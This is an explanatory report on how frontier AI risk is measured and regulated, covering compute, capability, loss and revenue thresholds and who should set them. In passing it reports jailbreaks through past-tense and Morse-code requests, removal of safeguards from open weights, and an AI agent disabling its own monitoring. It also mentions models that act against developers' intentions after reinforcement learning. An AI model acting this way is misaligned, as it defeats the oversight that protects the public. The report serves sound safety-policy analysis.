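# Metrics for the risks of generative AI foundation models, and who should define them

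## What is a risk metric, and what does a threshold do with it?

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can use or adapt for many tasks. The same model may draft a letter, write software and answer questions about organic chemistry. Laws usually call it a "general-purpose AI model", and the most capable of these models at any given time are called "frontier models". Governments and AI companies increasingly base obligations on measurements of these models. A statute may require a safety report from anyone who trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing, and a company may promise to restrict a model that scores too well on a test of dangerous knowledge. Such rules need a risk metric, which is a quantity with a procedure for measuring it, and a threshold, which is the level at which the rule takes effect. People disagree about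 which metrics rules should rely on, and about whether a public agency, private bodies or both should define them.

The vocabulary is loose, and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses one umbrella label for all the terms above for most purposes. "Frontier" has several definitions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, counts as frontier any general-purpose model or system at most a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, similarly requires a model to outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Statutes often use training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations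 (FLOP) used in training.

A model is also different from the product that customers see. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Testing the model alone can give quite different results from testing the whole system.

### Why many uses make risk hard to measure

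Until recently, teams built each AI model for one problem, such as deciding on a loan or spotting a cancer in an image, so testing the model also tested its use. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that this no longer holds for foundation models. Their example is a model that occasionally produces a false summary. The error hardly matters if someone is summarising a film review for personal use, but it may matter a great deal if the document is a legal contract. The error rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot measure the risk on its own.

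Engineers in older industries can estimate risk more easily than AI developers can. A nuclear power station has one clearly defined use, and its engineers can estimate the chance of an accident partly from how often components have failed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) makes this comparison and adds that AI developers worry more than aircraft makers do about deliberate misuse. People who misuse a model look for gaps in its testing. Bengio and colleagues describe one such gap, in which researchers got past a model's safety training simply by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Developers can also connect a model to new tools after release, which may give it abilities that nobody tested.

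### From a capability to a risk

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing safety standards. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A one-in-500 chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 people gives an expected harm of two deaths a year.

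Suppose that a model can explain a laboratory step that normally defeats amateurs who want to make a biological weapon. That is a capability. Several other things determine how much harm it leads to, and a rough formula puts them together:

Expected extra deaths per year = N × b × f × u × S

The values below are invented for illustration.

- N is the number of ill-intentioned people who can reach the model and ask about the step: 100 a year.
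- b is the chance that the model answers such a request, which depends on its behaviour: 0.2.
- f is the chance that the answer gets past the filters and monitoring around the model: 0.1.
- u is the uplift, the amount by which the explanation raises one person's chance of carrying out an attack: 0.001.
- S is the number of deaths if an attack succeeds: 1,000.

The product is two deaths a year. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, anyone can download them, strip out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. Both b and f then rise to roughly 1, and the expected harm rises to 100 deaths a year. If the developer instead offers the model only to vetted laboratories, and one ill-intentioned person gets access rather than 100, the expected harm falls to 0.02 deaths a year. These cases differ in the release condition, meaning who can use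 the model and how, although the model contains the same information about the laboratory step in each.

Risk managers call the risk before any protective measures "inherent" and the risk that remains afterwards "residual". In the example, the inherent risk is 100 deaths a year and the residual risk of the public service is two. These protective measures, called safeguards, include training a model to refuse.

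The formula is crude. For instance, it assumes each person makes one attempt, but real attackers try again. With ten independent attempts, the chance of getting a usable answer rises from 2% to about 18%, and the expected harm rises about ninefold. The values of b and f are also hard to estimate in advance. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. It distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, and calls for testing both. Propensity matters most for some harms. An AI agent that disables its own monitoring needs no malicious user, so N drops out of the calculation.

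### Metrics, indicators and thresholds

A topic such as "knowledge of virology" becomes a metric when someone fixes a quantity and a procedure for measuring it, for example the share of 200 laboratory questions that a model answers correctly with web search and ten attempts at each. The same model will probably score lower without the search tool or with only one attempt. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, further training and computing budget, and a score means little without a description of it. The measurement also has to be valid as well as repeatable. Song and colleagues judge that existing AI tests are often weak because they may reward test-taking tricks, produce results that don't carry over to real use, or miss the abstract property, such as deception, that they are meant to capture.

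An indicator is a metric that people watch because they expect it to rise and fall with a risk they cannot observe directly. The score on the 200 questions is an indicator for u in the formula, but it contains no information about N and very little about f.

A threshold attaches a consequence to a metric's value. For example, a threshold on the same score could be "Above 60%, the developer releases the model only to vetted laboratories." Companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which set out what the developer will do when a model reaches a given level. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives two reasons for fixing the level in advance: some safeguards take a long time to build, and without a prior commitment the decision tends to become ad hoc.

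A developer can write a threshold without a working metric behind it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a set of Anthropic's thresholds. One concerned the ability to give significant help with weapons of mass destruction to people with a basic technical background, but it did not put a number on "significant". Another defined a dramatic acceleration in the pace of AI progress numerically, but Anthropic had not indicated how it would measure the acceleration. Two competent testers could therefore disagree about whether the same model had crossed either threshold.

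### Four kinds of threshold

Developers and legislators use four kinds, which differ in how far they stand from the harm itself.

| Kind | What it limits | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The arithmetic operations that go into training | Easy to count, and predictable before training starts | A loose proxy, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless |
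| Capability threshold | Something the model can do | Closer to the hazard, and testable now | Leaves out who uses the model and in what setting |
| Outcome threshold | The model's contribution to a specified catastrophe | Stays relevant as capabilities change | Rests on a judgement about how much the model contributes |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | The most direct link to what society wants to avoid | Reliable estimates are very hard to produce |

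Compute thresholds are the most common kind in existing policy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records that the EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP and that a US executive order, since revoked, used 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends against relying on compute alone, and the Frontier Model Forum considers it at best a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

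Companies mostly prefer capability thresholds, which they often apply in two steps. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as an "if-then" structure. If a model shows the dangerous ability, the developer then asks whether it can release the model safely with safeguards in place. In the laboratory example, a high u leads the developer to examine b, f and N. The decision about release depends on how much risk remains after the safeguards.

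Risk thresholds are routine in other industries. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. No developer can currently compute with much confidence a comparable figure for a foundation model.

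The 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is based on outcomes. Meta names catastrophes it wants to prevent, works out scenarios that could lead to them, and asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to any scenario. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skills succeed at complex biological work. Meta starts from outcomes because it expects the list of catastrophes to change more slowly than the list of things a model can do. It calls its levels (moderate, high and critical) "risk thresholds", which is confusing because it attaches no probabilities to them. "Outcome" can also mean a model's observed effects after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers thresholds based on these effects, which measure harm that has already happened.

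### Four tasks behind every threshold

Putting a threshold into practice involves four tasks, and different people could do each of them.

1. Choose what to measure and how.
2. Set the acceptable level.
3. Run the tests.
4. Enforce the result.

In the laboratory example, biologists and test designers would write the 200 questions and specify the tools. Someone would then set the limit at 60%. A laboratory would test the model on the questions, and somebody with authority over the developer would stop an unrestricted release if the model scored 70%.

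Setting the acceptable level of risk is chiefly a value judgement. Scientists can help estimate that a release would cause, say, two expected deaths a year, but whether that is too many depends on the benefits, who receives them and who bears the danger. It also depends on how people feel about rare disasters. Two deaths every year and a one-in-500 annual chance of 1,000 deaths have the same expected value, but many people would not regard them as equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that questions about acceptable risk extend to "societal values, ethical frameworks, and democratic decision-making", and that developers should not have the final word on them. Legislators make this kind of judgement when they define catastrophic risk by a number of deaths or a sum of money.

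Choosing a baseline involves much of the same judgement, though it looks technical. Many developers consider only marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a rival's downloadable model already explains the laboratory step, a new model that explains it equally well adds almost no risk and passes. Ziosi and colleagues warn that over a series of such comparisons, the total danger can rise while each release looks harmless. A fixed baseline avoids this, though a company that keeps to one may fall behind less careful competitors.

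Choosing the measure and running the tests are mainly technical tasks, but choosing to measure help with weapons and not discrimination is a decision about which harms count. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability tests are poorly suited to threats to fundamental rights. Test results can also be ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. Whether uncertainty should count against the developer is a question about the burden of proof, which more biological research will not answer. Enforcement is mostly legal and administrative. It requires the power to demand information, impose a penalty or block a release, and some discretion over borderline cases.

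One company often performs all four tasks for its own models. Meta, for example, defines the catastrophes and the levels, and its staff run the evaluations, with outside experts when the company thinks it appropriate. Its Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk then decides whether to deploy the model. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

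### Two meanings of "independent"

Proposals to move some of these tasks out of the companies usually call for an independent body to do them. "Independent" can mean that the developers being tested do not own, fund or direct the body. It can also mean that the government of the day does not control it, so ministers cannot dictate a finding or dismiss its head over an embarrassing result.

A public agency can easily be independent of companies but not of ministers. No AI company controls the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. But the institute is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. An agency with its own statute, protected funding and a head on a fixed term would be more independent of both companies and ministers.

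Being private does not guarantee that a body is independent of developers or of government. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit outside government, but it depends on the support of the companies whose models are at issue. A private testing firm could be even less independent if developers paid its fees and chose whether to hire it again, and a minister could withdraw its licence at will. People who propose an "independent body" for AI testing generally mean a non-government organisation that the developer does not control, which leaves open how much influence a government would have over it.

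## How well does training compute stand in for risk?

Training compute is only indirectly related to the harm a model might cause, but lawmakers still use it, mainly because it is easy to measure.

### How to estimate it

For a language model, a good estimate needs only two numbers:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. For models that use only part of their network for each token, only the active parameters count.

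At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

A second way to estimate the total is from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip at its full rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, 5,000 of these chips would need nearly eleven weeks to reach 10^25 operations. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full rated speed.

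Two careful people can still get different totals, because many chips perform a multiplication and an addition in one fused step, which can be counted as one operation or two. The research group Epoch AI counts it as two in its database of AI models, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. Counting it as one would halve the total and put the 20-trillion-token model back under the EU threshold.

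The legal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is also no agreed standard for which computation to count. Estimates usually cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The EU Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler preferred to count pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. That reason has weakened as developers have used more compute for the later stages.

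### Why lawmakers chose it

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, at 10^26 operations, and the EU adopted its lower threshold in 2024. President Trump revoked the order, but California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, uses the same threshold as the order.

The scientific case rests on "scaling laws", the finding that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase training compute, along with data and parameters. Specific abilities are less predictable. The legal article gives the example of GPT-3, whose early, smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute is therefore a better guide to a model's general strength than to whether it has a particular dangerous skill.

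The practical case for using training compute is at least as important. A developer can calculate it before training starts, so it knows early which duties will apply. An outsider, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without learning how the model works. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* applies similar considerations to revising the state's own definitions. It directs the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how complex the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

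### How many models the lines catch

A fixed line catches more models every year as computing gets cheaper and budgets grow. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
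| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning assumed that the computing power available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The totals do not translate directly into numbers of regulated models because they include some that a developer might release only in China, for instance, and leave out models that other companies have modified. The forecast also probably misses some obscure models because it draws on a database of notable ones.

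Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that would rise automatically, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. In their median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

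A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would keep a regulator's workload steady, but it would be awkward to apply. In December 2026, Our World in Data's highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That would put the threshold at 9.4 × 10^25, close to California's fixed threshold. If the largest run grew 4.3-fold in the next year, in line with the long-run trend for notable models, the threshold would rise to about 4 × 10^26. A developer planning a run could not be sure what the threshold would be when the run finished. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, and about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

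Experts also disagree on where to set a fixed threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements that would prohibit training above a certain size. Four of them specify a limit, and the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

### How a fixed line loses its meaning

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on one scale to compare models released years apart, and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Earlier research cited in the legal article estimated that efficiency doubles every nine months. The table shows how much training compute it would take to match a model that once needed 10^26 FLOP.

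| Years later | Efficiency doubles every nine months | Efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 6 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 |

At the faster rate, if a model triggered the US executive order, an equally capable model trained two years later would fall below the EU threshold. A small developer may not get the full benefit, however. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones, so an efficiency gain measured at the frontier may be smaller in a run of 10^24 FLOP.

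This leaves regulators with a dilemma that Heim and Koessler recognised in 2024. The growing number of models is a reason to raise the compute threshold, but better efficiency is a reason to lower it. A threshold set relative to the largest training run solves only the first problem, because it rises each year even though the compute needed to reach any given dangerous ability is falling.

Reinforcement learning makes training compute a weaker guide to ability. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With a tenfold gain, the model in the first example, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would perform like one trained with 9 × 10^25. If the extra training added 10% to the total, the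 model would still be under the EU line. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet illustrate the effect. They were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index as 130, 133 and 140.

Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of text, and a model with 20 billion parameters trains on them. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP in all. The official total could therefore be 6 × 10^23 or 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on whether the law counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Neither figure includes the compute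 used to train the large model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways to get comparable capabilities while staying below a threshold.

Users can also increase a model's capability after training. A model that finds a working attack on a piece of software in 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, with no change in its training compute. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found that letting AI agents use more computation on a task changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. Yet *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging rules, and found that none of their compute thresholds covers computation at the time of use.

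One possible fix is the combined score suggested in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and the compute spent on use. This would probably track capability better, but it would lose much of the convenience of training compute. Customers decide how long to run a model, so a developer could not calculate the score before release. If the model's weights were public, nobody could calculate it reliably after release either.

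### Frontier models below 10^26

By the end of 2026, training compute had already become a less reliable stand-in for risk. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so a broader count would not put these models over 10^26.

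The effect on SB 53 depends on whether a company has any larger models. According to the National Law Review, a person becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a single model above 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must then publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Kaplan said only "most", so some Claude models may be above the threshold, and one commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the largest ones are. If so, the law covers Anthropic as a company but does not require a transparency report for its smaller models, even those that were the most capable in the world when it released them. The law would not apply at all to a company that kept every training run below 10^26 operations. Kaplan thinks a developer may in future be able to do this and remain at the frontier.

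*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. That would bring many of the missing models back within the law, but perhaps not for long. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, the cut would also roughly double the number of models to supervise by the end of 2028.

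### Compute as a first filter

People who defend compute thresholds mostly agree that compute is a poor measure of risk. Heim and Koessler would use compute only to select which models a regulator examines. Evaluations would then determine which safeguards each model needs. They accept that capability tests and risk estimates track danger more closely, but these are harder to carry out and can't tell a developer before training whether it will have any duties. Ansari also considers a compute threshold useful as a first screen but not enough to regulate models on its own.

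Using compute as a filter is a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, because the developer pays for some tests and the regulator can then relax its demands. It helps much less with dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter exempts them from those tests. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually. They criticised the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who had called fixed thresholds "shortsighted", for lacking nuance. For the 10^26 threshold, Hooker's warning now looks more accurate than their expectation.

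A training run above 10^26 FLOP is still strong evidence that a model deserves attention, but a smaller run is no longer good evidence that it doesn't. In 2025, before Anthropic released any of the models Kaplan describes, California's own expert report advised against relying on compute alone.

### Revenue as a companion test

California combines training compute with developer revenue. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill that became SB 53, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to the committee's later analysis. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report for its models, while one that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish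 a full framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Revenue has some advantages. Accountants already measure it, and better algorithms do not make it obsolete. It also gives some indication of how many people use a company's products and whether the company can afford to comply. California includes the revenue of affiliates, so a large technology company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

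But revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. A startup with billions of dollars from investors may have no sales, and California counts revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can release a powerful model well before the heavier duties apply. Developers who give away their models' weights may earn almost nothing from them, although anyone can then remove the safeguards. California applies the heavier duties only to companies that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, so the revenue test can shorten the list of companies but can't add a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations.

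Research spending would probably work better as a second way to bring developers under the law. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts the company's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of a developer's computing goes into experiments, synthetic data and serving customers, so a developer with small training runs can still have a large budget. A Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* has no compute test and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. In California, a bill introduced in December 2026 would keep a compute test but lower it to 10^25 FLOP. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply to developers that have trained at least one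 model above that threshold and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months.

Thresholds based on spending would cover a rich company with efficient algorithms, but not a ten-person company that distils a strong open model and publishes the result. Its revenue, budget and training run could all be small, so a regulator would have to test the model to find out what it can do.

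## Can general capability be measured on one scale?

Training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do, so a regulator might prefer to measure ability directly. But a model has thousands of abilities, and it may be excellent at algebra and poor at planning a week's work. Researchers have tried to summarise these abilities in four ways: finding the longest task the model can handle, combining many test scores into an index, measuring how well the model predicts text, and tracking how much of a laboratory's own research is done by AI systems.

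### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes on half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, applies the measure mainly to software work.

1. Testers collect tasks with checkable answers, ranging from a few minutes' work to several days'.
2. Skilled people do the tasks, and the testers record how long they take.
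3. The model attempts the same tasks.
4. The testers fit a curve to the model's success rate against task length and read off the point where it crosses 50%.

The usual curve is a logistic function:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 0.6 would complete about 86% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks. The longest task it would complete 80% of the time takes a person only 1.6 hours. A statute that mentioned a "time horizon" without a success rate could therefore mean either eight hours or 1.6. The 50% success rate that defines h is also not an obvious choice for judging danger, because an attacker who can easily retry may accept 5%.

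Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, reports that the doubling time for horizons has fallen from seven months to roughly four, which is about eightfold growth a year. Claude 3 Opus could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. If horizons kept doubling every four months, models would pass a threshold of a 40-hour working week about seven months after reaching 12 hours.

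Models can also become too capable for the tasks to measure. Anthropic quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. When a model completes nearly everything in the set, there are too few failures to show where the curve crosses 50%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposal on a capability index instead, partly for this reason. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make. Timing a single 100-hour task once takes a skilled person two and a half weeks of work.

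There is also some doubt about what the horizon measures. The forum post *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones demand specialist knowledge of machine learning. A model's horizon may therefore rise because it has learned more machine learning, even if it is no better at working for a long time. This matters little to someone who wants a rough indicator of progress in software, but more to a regulator who wants to infer how long a model could run a fraud or a cyberattack on its own.

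### Capability indexes

A capability index draws on many benchmarks at once, so it does not depend on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the best-known public version. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare candidates who sat different papers. Ho and colleagues, whose work underlies the index, model each score like this:

Expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

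C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values of all three that best reproduce the known scores. This puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, and a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that researchers can place a model on the scale even if it has been run on only some of the benchmarks.

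Suppose that α is 0.1 for two benchmarks.

| | Benchmark of difficulty 140 | Benchmark of difficulty 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with capability 150 | 73% | 18% |
| Model with capability 170 | 95% | 62% |

Scores on the easier benchmark are nearing the maximum, but the harder one still clearly separates the two models. The scale can continue upwards as long as someone keeps adding harder benchmarks.

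The units are arbitrary. If Epoch AI added ten points to every model and every benchmark, the formula would predict the same benchmark scores, so 160 has meaning only in relation to other models. The estimates are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's table of leading models, GPT-5.4 Pro scores 158.6, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 162.5. A threshold of 160 would fall inside the uncertainty intervals of all three.

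The distances between models are less reliable than their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a similar index from 4,605 benchmark scores to adjust AI prices for quality. Leaving out benchmarks that showed signs of contamination (questions leaking into training data) hardly changed the ranking of the models (0.998 agreement), but it moved the estimated rate of price change by 0.49 log points a year, against a headline figure of 0.73. Anterola and colleagues cite the opposite finding from Ho and colleagues, that the index's slope over time is fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. The two results concern different datasets and both may be right, but a regulator using the slope would have to recheck it whenever the list of benchmarks changed.

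Anthropic computes its own version of the index from a different selection of benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. A law that used a capability index score of 160 would therefore need to specify which version of the index it refers to.

### Pretraining loss

Developers can also measure a model straight after pretraining, before they have taught it to do anything useful. To find its loss, testers give it a passage it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

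Loss = −(1/n) × the sum of ln(probability of each correct token)

A lower loss is better. If the model assigned every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so here it would be 2, the same as for a random pick between two equally likely tokens each time.

Companies rarely publish their models' loss figures. OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026, and his post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for making loss a shared safety metric. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

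Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the tools that now monitor models' written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear in the next range and says that developers may not be testing for them. This is a good reason to want a general metric, since a test of dangerous knowledge can only detect dangers that somebody thought of.

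Loss also has practical advantages. Kaplan, who replied for Anthropic in December, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Better algorithms let a developer reach a lower loss with the same compute, so a compute threshold becomes obsolete in a way that a loss limit would not.

The published figures suggest that a limit would soon matter. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year, after February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Part of the acceleration could be an artefact, because OpenAI measured loss on a small set of its own code. In *OpenAI Shares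 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that this shaped the graph, but doubts that it did.

### Where loss and ability part company

Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. One example is the Claude Sonnet models described earlier, and Kaplan's reply also uses OpenAI's models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the losses and the scores on Anthropic's index.

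| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their index scores are more than 15 points apart. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. thezvi notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from other stages of training.

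Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tried to measure how much progress would continue under a loss limit. The study used loss and release date to predict the Epoch AI index scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. The true effect might be smaller, because companies under a limit would presumably move staff and computing into reinforcement learning.

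According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also worries that this shift toward reinforcement learning could make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. So a limit on loss might slow development while making each new model somewhat more dangerous.

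A developer could also raise its model's loss on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet it has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z. An auditor would notice this, but subtler changes to the training data or objective would be harder to judge, and some would have legitimate purposes.

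Companies' models divide text into tokens differently, which makes loss per token hard to compare, but measuring loss per character is a fairly simple solution. Suppose that two models assign the same probability to a 1,000-character passage, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.625, but both have a loss of 0.2 per character. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any per-token limit. The companies would still have to use the same text, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make a shared dataset quite easily.

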